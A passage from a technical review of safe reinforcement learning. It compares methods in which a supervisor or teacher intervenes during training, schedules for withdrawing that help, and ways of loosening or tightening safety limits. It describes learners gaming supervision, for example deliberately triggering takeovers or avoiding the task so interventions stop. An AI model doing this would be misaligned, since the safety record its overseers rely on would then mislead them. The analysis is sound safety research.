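Here p rises from 0 to 1 over the next 168,000 steps, and F₀ is the limit at the start of this phase. Starting from 70 newtons, the limit falls to about 45 newtons after a quarter of the phase, 25 after half and 2 after nine tenths. It reaches zero at the end of the phase and stays there. The robot gets no support during testing or deployment.

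The early stages respond to the robot's progress, but the final phase doesn't. Once it starts, a robot that falls more often can't get its support back, and because of the 72,000-step deadline, even a robot that never reached stage 4 goes through it. In a simulator, the only harm is failed training.

This kind of support may suit gradual withdrawal better than the ledge does. A posture that works with 45 newtons of help probably needs only a small correction at 44, so the best policy changes gradually, whereas on the ledge it changes abruptly at a single point.

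## Can interventions end by themselves as the learner improves?

A supervisor acts only when the learner triggers it, so interventions can become rare even while the supervisor stays fully switched on. This requires no withdrawal schedule, but the learner needs an incentive to avoid triggering the supervisor, which an intervention penalty can provide.

### A charge for every rescue

In CISR, the training algorithm adjusts the penalty for each rescue, but a designer can also fix it in advance. At the junction, any penalty above 8 points per rescue makes the detour the better route. If the supervisor always intervenes in time, the robot can learn this without falling.

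The size of the penalty affects how fast the robot learns. Suppose the robot values the ledge at 10 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. With a penalty of 40, the first rescue counts as −40 plus the 10 points the robot still expects from the junction, or −30. The estimate drops to 6, and the robot switches to the detour. With a penalty of 10, the first rescue lowers the estimate only to 9, so the robot tries the ledge again.

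Penalizing the robot each time the supervisor rescues it can also teach caution where the environment's rewards favour risk. If a fall loses only 1 point and the detour earns 7, a robot whose supervisor is gradually withdrawn keeps using the ledge, but a penalty above 12 points per rescue makes it take the detour. The designer's penalty then determines how much risk the robot takes, regardless of the environment's reward for a fall.

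Once the robot prefers the detour, rescues nearly stop. If it still tries the ledge in one episode out of twenty, it needs about one rescue per hundred episodes. The argument behind CISR's limit on rescues implies that removing a supervisor has no effect if the learner never triggers it.

### Ending the episode at the first intervention

In Snake, a penalty of 100 points per blocked corridor only partly taught the safety rule, so a penalty alone does not guarantee success. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, worked out conditions under which a penalty is enough. Their method, SAILR, has a *backup policy*, μ, that can keep the learner safe, for instance by braking, but need not be able to perform the task.

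For each proposed action a in state s, SAILR estimates Q̄(s, a). This is the probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the learner takes that action and the backup policy acts from then on, with later failures counting slightly less. SAILR compares this with the risk of letting the backup policy act immediately:

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu)$$

Researchers call such a difference an *advantage*. The supervisor intervenes when it exceeds a threshold η.

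Suppose a backup policy that brakes the robot intervenes when the learner's proposed action is riskier than braking by more than 0.05. If braking carries a risk of 0.01 and the proposed action 0.20, the backup policy takes over. If the robot is already sliding on ice, braking might carry a risk of 0.60 and the proposed action 0.62. The learner then keeps control, because braking would be only slightly safer. A shield with a fixed risk limit of 0.05 would block both actions on the ice.

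After an intervention, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but the learner's training episode ends at the action it proposed. The learner gets a reward of −1 for that action and no credit for what the backup policy achieves afterwards. In SAILR's setting, ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and an unsafe state gives a reward of 0, so triggering the supervisor lowers the learner's return more than a real failure would.

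At the junction, SAILR would stop the robot before it stepped onto the ledge, because the ledge has a 0.2 risk of a fall and the detour has none. Each time the robot chose the ledge, it would receive −1 and get no second attempt.

The penalty also simplifies training. Unlike CISR, SAILR has no separate limit on rescues, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the learner.

### What SAILR's guarantee depends on

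Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's failure probability after training, with the supervisor gone. Leaving out a cap that matters only when the bound is too loose to be useful, it reads

$$\text{failure probability} \;\le\; \bar Q(\text{start},\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting point. In the second term, σ is the most that the estimate can understate the risk at a single step. The last term, ε, is the gap between the trained policy's return and the best possible return in the penalised problem.

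As in CISR's proof, the learner's extra risk without the supervisor is at most the probability that it would have triggered an intervention. Each trigger earns the learner at least one point less than an action the supervisor would have allowed, so a policy that often triggers interventions cannot be close to the best one.

The bound is loose for realistic numbers. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so a policy that falls 1% short of the best has ε = 1, and a bound of 1 on a probability rules nothing out. A threshold of 0.01 also adds 1 to the bound, because the learner could take a slightly risky action at every step. For σ and η to add no more than one percentage point, their sum would have to stay below 0.0001.

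The guarantee also requires that wherever the supervisor blocks an action, it allows at least one other. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property *partial*. The best policy in the penalised problem then never triggers the supervisor. Without this property, triggering the supervisor may be part of the best policy.

Suppose a robot can collect 5 points in an alley, but leaving it always triggers a rescue. If each rescue carries a penalty of 1, the trip earns 4 points, compared with 0 for staying out. The robot therefore learns to enter the alley, even though it won't be rescued there once the engineer removes the supervisor.

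Advantage-based rules avoid this problem. In any state, the action with the lowest estimated risk is at least as safe as the backup policy, so the rule never blocks it. This guarantee can fail if the backup policy can do things the learner cannot, such as pressing an external kill switch. For that case, Wagener and colleagues have to assume that the learner always has an acceptable action of its own.

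This protection can also lower the learner's performance. If the best policy would trigger the supervisor with probability P, the bound allows the learner's return to fall short by 2P/(1 − γ), plus ε. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.1, the first term is 20 points out of a possible 100. Wagener and colleagues suggest refining the risk estimates with new data during training, which can reduce unnecessary interventions.

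### SAILR on two simulated robots

In the first experiment, a point-shaped robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed, but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. The backup policy brought the robot to a stop. In the second, a simulated two-legged robot called half-cheetah earned reward for running fast while one part of its body stayed within a range of heights.

Wagener and colleagues trained the learners with PPO and measured their return and episode length without the supervisor. On the point robot, every version of SAILR did better than the constrained-learning methods on both measures and had fewer violations during training. On half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the other methods. Without the supervisor, its learners performed about as well as those trained with one established method, constrained policy optimisation.

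The half-cheetah experiments used two kinds of supervisor. One predicted the height of the body part after the proposed action and intervened if it would leave a slightly narrowed range. The other used a model to plan several steps ahead. The first supervisor allowed no violations during training, but its learners were consistently unsafe without it, while learners trained with the planning supervisor were consistently safe on their own.

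Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably left some states with no acceptable action. A body part that is already rising fast may leave the range whatever the robot does next. Because the rule checks only one step ahead, it would intervene too late for the learner to have an alternative. On training violations alone, the simple rule would have ranked at least as high as the planner.

### An expert that takes over

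In Expert Guided Policy Optimisation (EGPO), the supervisor is an expert at the task, whereas the backup policy in SAILR may know nothing about it. Peng, Li and colleagues compare the expert to a driving instructor who sits beside the student in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021). At each step the learner proposes an action, which goes ahead if the expert would choose it with at least a certain probability. Otherwise the expert acts.

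When the expert can drive the whole route, a learner can get a high reward by always proposing dangerous actions so that the expert takes over, but it cannot finish the task alone. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues limit the average number of expert-controlled steps per episode. The training algorithm penalizes the learner for each such step and adjusts the penalty according to how far the learner is over the limit.

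The usual method adjusts the penalty on takeovers by adding up past excess over the limit, which makes the penalty overshoot and oscillate. Peng and colleagues used a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing. They report that training became more stable. When they removed the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent and the car drove at the edge of the road.

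For states where the expert took over, EGPO also lowers the estimated value of the actions the learner would have chosen and raises that of the expert's actions. This counters the action aliasing that misled the robot teams studied by Gadipudi and colleagues.

Peng and colleagues prove a bound on the risk during training that is proportional to the expert's failure rate. The bound covers the expert and learner together, so it does not limit the learner's risk after the expert leaves. Yang and colleagues found that the EGPO student was unsafe by itself in Safety Gym, although they tested an adapted version without the penalty on interventions.

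### A teacher that the student can outperform

Comparing the student's actions with the teacher's is a poor way to decide when to intervene if the teacher is mediocre. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The teacher prefers to follow and the student wants to overtake. If the teacher takes over whenever the student acts differently, the car stays behind the slow vehicle for the rest of the road, and the student never learns to overtake.

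Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares expected results instead. The teacher intervenes in state s if

$$V^{\text{teacher}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{student}}\big[Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon_1$$

The first term is the teacher's expected return if it drives from the current state. The second is the expected return if the student chooses the next action and the teacher drives afterwards. A student that overtakes keeps control as long as the estimated return for overtaking is high enough.

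These estimates come from ten neural networks, trained while the teacher drives alone with random noise added to its actions. The teacher also takes over when the ten estimates differ widely, because this suggests that the student has reached a situation that was rare or absent in the networks' training data.

In TS2C, the student loses one point for any action that leads directly to a state where the teacher has to intervene. This penalises the action that created the danger rather than the one the student proposed once it was already in danger.

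Unlike in SAILR, the episode continues after a takeover, and the student's value estimates include the rewards the teacher then earns. As in the ledge example, the penalty works only if it exceeds what the student gains from being rescued. In the driving experiments, reaching the destination earned 20 points. A student that needed five steps of help to get there would lose about 5 points, far less than it gained by arriving. Xue and colleagues found that removing the penalty hurt performance, and they note that it may need adjusting to match the scale of rewards in other environments.

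### What happens to the bounds as interventions fall

Xue and colleagues also prove why fewer interventions should help the student when it is alone. A student trained on shared driving learns from situations that it might never reach by itself, and may meet others for which it has no data. Let d be the distribution of states that a policy visits. Then

$$\lVert d_{\text{shared}} - d_{\text{student}} \rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \pi_{\text{student}} \rVert_1$$

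Here β is the intervention rate, weighted towards states where the two policies differ most. Each pair of vertical bars denotes the difference between two distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). When β is 0, the student is always in control and the two state distributions are the same.

With γ = 0.99 and an average difference of 0.5 between the policies, an intervention rate of 5% gives a bound of about 2.5, which rules nothing out. A rate of 0.1% gives 0.05. The bound is therefore informative about the student alone only when the intervention rate is very small.

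Another of their bounds loosens as the rate falls. It limits how much worse the shared driving can be than the teacher's:

$$J_{\text{shared}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{teacher}} - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_1}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is the average return. Fewer interventions make the shared driving more like the student's and less like the teacher's, so the teacher's performance guarantees less. With the threshold of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used in the driving simulator, the permitted shortfall is close to 120 points when interventions are rare, six times the reward for arriving.

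The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Xue and colleagues trained students on 100 simulated road scenes and tested them on 50 others, with teachers of high, medium and low ability. The TS2C students reached similar performance within 200,000 steps with all three teachers, and outperformed the weaker teachers on the new roads. EGPO's students did much worse with the medium and low teachers. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures, combined, during training.

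### A threshold that follows the intervention rate

SAILR and TS2C keep the intervention threshold fixed, while *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* adjusts it according to the intervention rate. Its method, SRATRL, trains a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. Driving too close to another vehicle has a cost between 0 and 1, which starts to rise when the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second that distance is 24 metres, so a gap of 12 metres has a cost of 0.5.

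Control passes to the teacher much as in SaGui's control-switch rule, but only when the student's cost exceeds the threshold τ. After each round of 4,000 steps, the program updates the threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r)$$

where r̂ is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control and r* is the target share. The threshold cannot go below 0 or above a fixed maximum. With a target of 5% and a recent rate of 25%, the threshold falls by 0.1 and the teacher becomes stricter. With a recent rate of 1%, it rises by 0.02.

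This rule pushes the intervention rate away from its 5% target. When the rate is above 5%, the teacher becomes stricter, which raises the rate further, until the teacher takes over at the slightest cost. The threshold can rise only once the student brings the rate below 5% despite this strictness. From then on, each increase in the threshold makes interventions rarer, so the program raises it again.

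Starting with a strict teacher is a sensible test of the student, but the threshold can later rise without the student improving. If the teacher never intervenes, the threshold can climb from 0 to 0.8 in 32 rounds, about a quarter of training, provided its maximum is that high. At a threshold of 0.8 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the teacher would take over only if the gap shrank below 4.8 metres, less than the length of a car. A student that regularly drove 6 metres behind other cars at that speed would have an intervention rate of zero.

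The paper's theoretical result bounds how far the return of the shared driving can differ from the teacher's, and the bound tightens as the teacher intervenes more. Like the second TS2C bound, it therefore gives no assurance about the student alone. It is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a student that gives every action a probability of at least 1%, the bound excludes nothing unless the teacher has over 99.6% of the control, in the weighted sense. The researchers do not claim that it guarantees safety.

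### Was the lane-changing student tested alone?

After training, the researchers tested each method in light, medium and heavy traffic, with 100 episodes for each of several random seeds. They also tested each method among cars that replayed movements recorded on an American highway. The table gives the share of episodes with a crash.

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Replayed real traffic |
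|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| SRATRL with a fixed intervention setting | 7% | 6% | 9% | not reported |
| EGPO | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Teacher's policy, trained further on the new task | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |

Averaged over the three traffic densities, SRATRL had about one crash per hundred episodes, 75% fewer than PPO-Lagrangian, which trains without a teacher and had about five. The advantage over EGPO was smaller and disappeared in light traffic. In the replayed traffic, SRATRL still crashed in one episode out of eleven.

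SRATRL's main results very probably describe the student driving alone, although the researchers do not say that they switched the teacher off during testing. In a separate comparison of the teacher and the "final student" in medium traffic, the student's results exactly match the main results. The figures would mean little if the teacher could still take over during testing.

That comparison also makes it unlikely that the student merely copied its teacher. Both crashed in 1% of episodes, but the student earned a reward of 47.3 and averaged 21.8 metres per second, while the teacher alone earned 30.4 and averaged 18.8. The student's average cost was 0.11 per episode, so it did not exploit the more lenient threshold by driving close to other cars.

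Replacing the moving threshold with a fixed setting barely changed the reward but raised the crash ratio to between 6% and 9%. The researchers removed three components one at a time, and removing the moving threshold affected crashes most. Zhou and colleagues also trained their student agents with a takeover rule, and those agents likewise did better in tests when the teacher's influence declined.

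### What does a falling intervention rate measure?

Researchers often treat a falling intervention rate as a sign that the learner is becoming more independent. The rate is easy to record and can be measured without testing the learner unsupervised. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people correct robots at work, is a typical case. Its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for a rival system. But ARMADA began with more interventions, because one of its features calls for extra human help in the first round, so its rate had further to fall.

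A learner can lower its intervention rate by avoiding the task. Suppose an overcautious supervisor stops one crossing in five on a completely safe bridge, sends the robot back, and penalizes it 48 points each time. By the same calculation as for the ledge, the bridge is worth 10 − 48/4 = −2 points. The robot does better by staying where it is, which earns 0 points, and its intervention rate drops to zero. Recording task success alongside the intervention rate exposes this problem, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) records both for robots that handle objects.

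Fewer interventions can also reflect a more lenient supervisor, as with SRATRL's rising threshold. In TS2C, Xue and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep the average rate below 5%, so the low rate partly reflects that choice. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed cutoff for tasks that always start from the same position. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program disables all later ones, so the rate stays at zero whatever the robot does.

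Human interventions sometimes become less frequent because another supervisor takes over some of the work. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions and a higher success rate than HiL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot during training. Part of the reduction came from an automatic system that detects when the robot is stuck and helps it recover. *UniIntervene++* therefore records the share of time each controller, including the learner, is in charge.

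The intervention rate also depends on how the supervisor judges actions. Xue and colleagues found that EGPO's rate stayed high throughout training because the teacher stepped in whenever the student acted differently from it. In the lane-changing experiments, though, EGPO's rate fell gradually. When Xue and colleagues gave EGPO a teacher that varied its actions less, the teacher intervened more often and the student did badly. A less variable teacher gives a low probability to more of the student's actions, including safe ones.

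Some methods train the learner directly to agree with its supervisor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training objective that pulls the policy's proposals towards actions the filter would allow. The learner can then work out how to correct an action, which it can't do from a penalty that only marks the action as wrong. Interventions also become rarer and smaller, but if the filter misjudges a danger, the learner copies the mistake and the intervention rate still falls.

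Human supervisors' habits affect when they intervene. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled, so their intervention rate reflected slowness as much as danger. Their corrections were better than the robot's own choice in only about 52% to 70% of cases. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of human interventions strongly affected learning. The researchers had the same person supervise every method they compared and wrote guidelines for when to step in.

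A low intervention rate per step can still mean frequent interventions per episode. If the supervisor intervenes on 0.1% of steps and episodes last 1,000 steps, it intervenes once per episode on average, and each intervention may be preventing an accident.

The record of interventions is most useful when both the supervisor's rule and the learner's policy stay fixed. Every episode without an intervention then shows what the learner would have done alone. If a learner completes 990 of 1,000 supervised episodes with no intervention and no violation, it would probably be safe alone in roughly 99% of episodes or more. The record doesn't show how the other ten would have ended without the supervisor.

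## Should safety limits loosen or tighten during training?

A designer can keep the same safeguard throughout training but change the limit it enforces, so that actions blocked early on are allowed later, or the reverse. This limit is usually either a shield's threshold δ, which is the highest risk allowed in an action, or the safety budget d, which is the highest average cost the learner may incur per episode.

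Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten deliveries per shift. For each one, it can take a dry corridor with no risk of slipping, a wet shortcut that saves one minute but has a 2% risk, or an oily shortcut that saves two minutes but has a 5% risk. Each slip has a cost of 1 and does not end the shift.

| Rule | What the robot may do in one shift | Most slips per shift, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.02 | Wet shortcut ten times | 0.2 |
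| Threshold 0.05 | Either shortcut ten times | 0.5 |
| Budget 0.1 | Wet shortcut five times, or oily shortcut twice | 0.1 |
| Budget 0.2 | Wet shortcut ten times, or oily shortcut four times | 0.2 |

Raising the threshold lets the robot take a new route any number of times. Raising the budget lets it take risky routes more often but opens no new ones. A shield also stops the action itself, whereas with a budget, the training algorithm only adjusts the policy afterwards if the robot has exceeded it.

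### Moving a shield's threshold

For the robot at the junction, one attempt in five on the ledge ends in a fall. If the threshold δ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the shield blocks every attempt on the ledge until δ reaches 0.2, and none after that. For this action, the gradual schedule has the same effect as removing the shield suddenly. Random fading instead removes protection from all actions at the same rate.

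Raising the threshold loosens the shield gradually only across many actions, because the shield allows the less risky ones first. Suppose the robot also meets ledges with a 2% risk of a fall. They are worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 points, slightly less than the detour's 8, so the robot can learn from them that ledges are worse than the detour while the shield still blocks the most dangerous ones. It learns this slowly, since it falls only about once in 50 attempts, and the experience helps only if the robot treats the two kinds of ledge as similar.

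*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* does the reverse, lowering the threshold δ from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. Under that schedule, the shield allows the ledge at first and the robot falls. By the time δ drops below 0.2, the robot may already prefer the detour, so the shield has nothing to block. But the falls happen when the policy is least trained. SRATRL adjusts its threshold based on how often the teacher has recently had to step in, instead of following a fixed schedule.

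### Simmer: start strict, then relax

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* presents Simmer, a method that starts with a small safety budget and raises it to the intended one. Simmer uses no supervisor. The researchers had noticed that learning algorithms usually produce a burst of unsafe behaviour early in training, and that the burst is smaller with a smaller budget. They suspect that a policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, so it makes sense for this to happen while the limit is tight.

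Simmer also tells the learner how much of its budget is left. This number, the *safety state* z, starts at d and changes at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

where c is the cost at that step and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, this is plain subtraction.

The researchers illustrate the need for the safety state with two routes that cross inside a hazard zone. For example, suppose one route spends 5 seconds in the zone before the crossing and 15 after it, while the other spends 15 before and 5 after. Both stay within a budget of 20 seconds, but a robot that starts on the second route and switches to the first at the crossing spends 30 seconds in the zone. The surroundings at the crossing look the same from either route, so a policy that observes only the surroundings can't detect that switching would exceed the budget. The safety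 state distinguishes the two cases because it is 15 in one and 5 in the other.

The policy takes the safety state as an input, so something has to keep measuring cost during deployment.

A fixed timetable for raising the budget cannot respond when the learner becomes unsafe. The researchers therefore designed two controllers that can also lower it:

- *PI-Simmer* compares the learner's cost with a reference budget from a timetable that the designer wrote in advance. It moves the actual budget by a small multiple of the difference, plus a smaller multiple of the sum of recent differences, so persistent overspending has a growing effect. With the settings from the pendulum experiment, one round of training that overspends by 10 lowers the budget by about 0.15.
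- *Q-Simmer* has no timetable. A small Q-learning program moves up or down a list of possible budgets. When the learner has clearly overspent, the program earns 2 points for lowering the budget and loses 1 for keeping or raising it. When the learner is well within the budget, the program earns 2 for raising it, 1 for keeping it and loses 1 for lowering it.

In the pendulum experiment, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright, and every attempt had to stay within a budget for time spent in a forbidden range of angles. After an initial burst of violations, both controllers went over budget in far fewer attempts than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. PI-Simmer did better than Q-Simmer, but its designer had to decide in advance when the budget should rise.

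### What Simmer saved in Safety Gym

For the harder Safety Gym tasks, the researchers raised the budget from 10 to 25 on a simple schedule, in steps of 5. They compared this with PID Lagrangian, a strong existing method, which trained with a budget of 25 throughout. The table gives the return and cost per episode at the end of training, and the average cost over all of training, converted to cost per 1,000 steps.

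| Task | Final return: Simmer / fixed | Final cost: Simmer / fixed | Training cost per 1,000 steps: Simmer / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 25.2 / 26.2 | 24.6 / 25.6 | 17.7 / 25.1 |
| Point robot, button | 10.4 / 10.5 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 18.3 / 25.6 |
| Point robot, push | 10.3 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 17.7 / 22.8 |
| Car, goal | 24.0 / 27.5 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 17.8 / 25.5 |
| Car, button | 1.9 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 18.1 / 25.5 |
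| Car, push | 8.0 / 6.7 | 17.6 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

Simmer reduced safety cost during training by 22% to 30%, mostly because the early stages had lower limits and the learners incurred roughly as much cost as each stage allowed. The four limits, 10, 15, 20 and 25, average 17.5, and in five of the six tasks the Simmer learner's cost was between 17.7 and 18.3 per 1,000 steps, which is about one episode.

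Simmer's final policies were no safer than those trained with a fixed budget. Their final cost was higher in four tasks and lower in two, and most of these differences were smaller than the variation within each result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the budget during training, because only the Simmer learners had the safety state.

The safety state may matter more than the schedule in some tasks. When the pendulum only had to meet its limit on average, giving the learner the safety state was enough to remove almost all violations. The researchers concluded that the two controllers can be redundant there. They also acknowledge that Simmer needs more training data because the learner in effect learns a series of policies. Lowering the starting budget, they add, shrinks the initial burst but doesn't remove it.

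### Relaxed exploration: start loose, then tighten

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend starting with loose limits and tightening them during training. They compare this to training rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water before hypothermia sets in. The workers can practise in warmer water, where they have fifteen minutes, and cut their time as they improve.

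In the formal version of this problem, called RECRL, the learner has a loose cost limit during training and must fully meet a stricter one at deployment. Shperberg and colleagues consider the looser training limit acceptable only where training is safe, either because it happens in an accurate simulator or because the real environment allows a harmless practice period. In a simulator, the training limit can be infinite.

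A strict limit can prevent the learner from finding any solution. In RiverGrid, a small grid world, the learner has to reach a goal on the far side of a river. The shortest crossing takes five river tiles, which is exactly the limit. Two standard algorithms, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and PPO-Lagrangian, never found the crossing when they trained under that limit. Both learned to stay at the start and enter no river tiles.

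The method that Shperberg and colleagues propose, Cost-Limit Curriculum (CLiC), gives the same algorithms a looser limit that shrinks during training. Three of its schedules are fixed in advance. With p as the completed fraction of training, the linear one is

$$d(p) = p\,d_{\text{deploy}} + (1-p)\,d_{\text{train}}$$

The cosine schedule keeps the limit loose for longer than the linear one, and the exponential schedule tightens it sooner. If the limit falls from 100 to 25, halfway through training it is about 53 under the exponential schedule, 62.5 under the linear one and 78 under the cosine one. Both algorithms found the five-tile crossing with all three schedules.

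### What loose training costs

Each episode under a loose limit can incur more cost than deployment would allow. Shperberg and colleagues bound the total for CPO under the linear schedule:

$$\text{total cost over } B \text{ episodes} \;\le\; \frac{B\,(d_{\text{train}} + d_{\text{deploy}})}{2} \;+\; \text{CPO's worst-case overshoot}$$

For 1,000 practice sessions that shrink from fifteen minutes to three, the first term is 9,000 minutes in the water, compared with 3,000 if every session had the three-minute limit. A designer with a maximum tolerable total can use the formula to choose the starting limit.

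This is less useful than it looks because CPO can exceed its limit at any update, and the bound on that overshoot contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. If CPO's step size is 0.01 and an update changes the expected cost of acting in any state by at most 0.01, the bound still allows the cost per episode to exceed the limit by 14 units.

A learner that starts under a loose limit can also pick up unsafe behavior that it keeps after the limit tightens. In a second RiverGrid map, the learner may enter only one river tile, and a dry path leads around the water to the goal. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian found the dry path when they trained under the strict limit from the start. Under each of the three fixed schedules, both ended with a policy that broke the deployment limit.

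### A schedule that waits for the learner

To correct this, CLiC has a dynamic version that changes the limit only when the learner's average reward and cost have stopped changing much between two successive windows of episodes. If the learner has settled above its limit, the program adds random noise to the policy to dislodge it. If it has settled within the limit, the new limit becomes

$$d_{\text{new}} = \max\!\Big(d_{\text{deploy}},\; C - \frac{C - d_{\text{deploy}}}{B-b}\Big)$$

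where C is the learner's recent average cost and B − b is the number of training episodes left. With this version, both algorithms found the dry path on the second map.

The formula tightens the limit slowly. If the learner uses 40 units of its safety allowance, the deployment limit is 25 and 1,000 episodes remain, the new limit is 39.985. The limit can change at most once per window, so with windows of 100 episodes and a learner that always uses its full allowance, ten changes would close only about 3% of the gap to the deployment limit. The formula starts from what the learner used, not from the old limit, so much of the tightening has to come from the learner using less than it is allowed.

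Shperberg and colleagues then tested CLiC on three Safety Gym tasks with a car robot in the most crowded type of environment. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the deployment limit applied for the last 5%. The table shows how much higher returns were than when the same algorithm trained under the deployment limit throughout, with each range covering the three tasks.

| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
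|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% |
| Linear | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% |
| Dynamic | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% |

Gains of several hundred percent probably mean that the strictly trained learner earned very little, as in RiverGrid, so the smaller gains better indicate how much CLiC helps an algorithm that already works. Among the fixed schedules, the exponential one added the least cost during training and the cosine one the most, as their limits suggest. The dynamic schedule added about as much cost as the linear one.

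The final policy met the deployment limit under PPO-Lagrangian and broke it under CPO, with or without CLiC.

### Rules that relax as the learner gains skills

The schedules so far move a number. Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, change the content of the rule instead. Their method, Progressive Safeguarded Learning (PSL), begins with simple prohibitions and adds exceptions. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, the progression is:

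1. Never touch lava, and never touch a creeper (a monster).
2. Both stay forbidden after the learner has collected wood.
3. Once the learner has taken wood to a workbench, where it could build a bridge, it may cross lava.
4. Once it has also collected iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword, it may approach a creeper.

A *safeguard* in PSL is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states, such as "no wood yet" or "has been to the workbench", and changes state according to what the learner encounters. If the learner touches lava too early, the safeguard enters a state it can never leave, which marks the episode as unsafe. The safeguard replaces the learner's reward with a penalty but doesn't block the action, so it isn't a shield as this report uses the term, and the learner can break the rule any number of times.

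The learner also observes the machine's condition. As with Simmer's safety state, this lets it tell apart two situations that look identical on the map, such as standing at the lava with and without a bridge. The policy still needs the machine after training.

PSL keeps a separate set of network weights for each condition. When the learner first reaches a new one, its weights θ move towards those of the condition before it:

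$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \Gamma\,(\theta_{\text{previous}} - \theta)$$

With Γ = 1 the learner starts with an exact copy, and with Γ = 0.5 it starts halfway. A learner that has just built a bridge therefore begins by avoiding lava and has to learn that crossing is now safe. If the rules relaxed in one step and the learner inherited nothing, it would have to learn about lava from scratch.

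Omi and colleagues prove that, for any penalty lower than the ordinary reward, the best policy under their scheme is also the one most likely to obey the rule. But the proof assumes that every safe step earns the same reward. When rewards differ, a small penalty may not be enough, just as losing 1 point per fall did not keep the robot off the ledge when the detour earned 7. Their experiments also suggest that the penalty's size matters, because a larger one significantly reduced violations during training.

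### Gridworld, ViZDoom and a language model

In the grid world, each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.95 and in a random direction otherwise. Omi and colleagues ran each method ten times and compared PSL with three alternatives: ordinary reinforcement learning; intrinsic fear, which also penalises states shortly before an accident; and a learner trained under the final rule from the start.

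PSL earned about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning and intrinsic fear had orders of magnitude more violations than PSL. The learner that began with the final rule had more violations than PSL and a lower return, because it never explored the most rewarding parts of the map. This last comparison is the most informative, since both learners ended with the same rule and penalty and differed only in the progression.

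A second experiment used ViZDoom, a version of the first-person shooter *Doom* in which the learner sees only the screen image. The learner was not allowed to enter lava until it had picked up protective equipment, or to open the door to an enemy until it also had a weapon. Over ten runs, PSL matched the reward of ordinary reinforcement learning and had the fewest violations of the four methods.

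For the third experiment, Omi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, to judge whether a short Python program that opens a network connection was safe to deploy. The model answered 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. An automatic judge with written instructions gave 10 points for an answer that followed the current rule and −10 for one that did not. There were three rules in turn:

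- any network address and any port number is safe;
- only port 8080 is safe, with any address;
- only port 8080 is safe, and the address must not be blank or 0.0.0.0, which would accept connections from every network the machine is attached to.

With this progression the model's average reward rose during training. A model that trained only on the third rule failed to reach a meaningful reward.

This experiment tightens the rule during training, the reverse of the order in the games. The first rule accepts every program, so a model that always answers 1 gets full marks, and each later rule rejects more. The experiment also doesn't count violations, because the model only labels programs and a wrong label does no harm during training. The result supports the idea that a hard rule is easier to learn in stages, but it gives little evidence about whether loosening a rule keeps a learner safe.

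### Shields that set their own strictness

Some recent shields change their strictness without a schedule. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) describes a wheeled robot whose shield plans several steps ahead and picks a safe velocity close to the one the learner proposed. The shield gives each obstacle a weight, where an ordinary shield of this kind would strictly enforce a minimum distance, and a second learner adjusts the weights while the robot drives.

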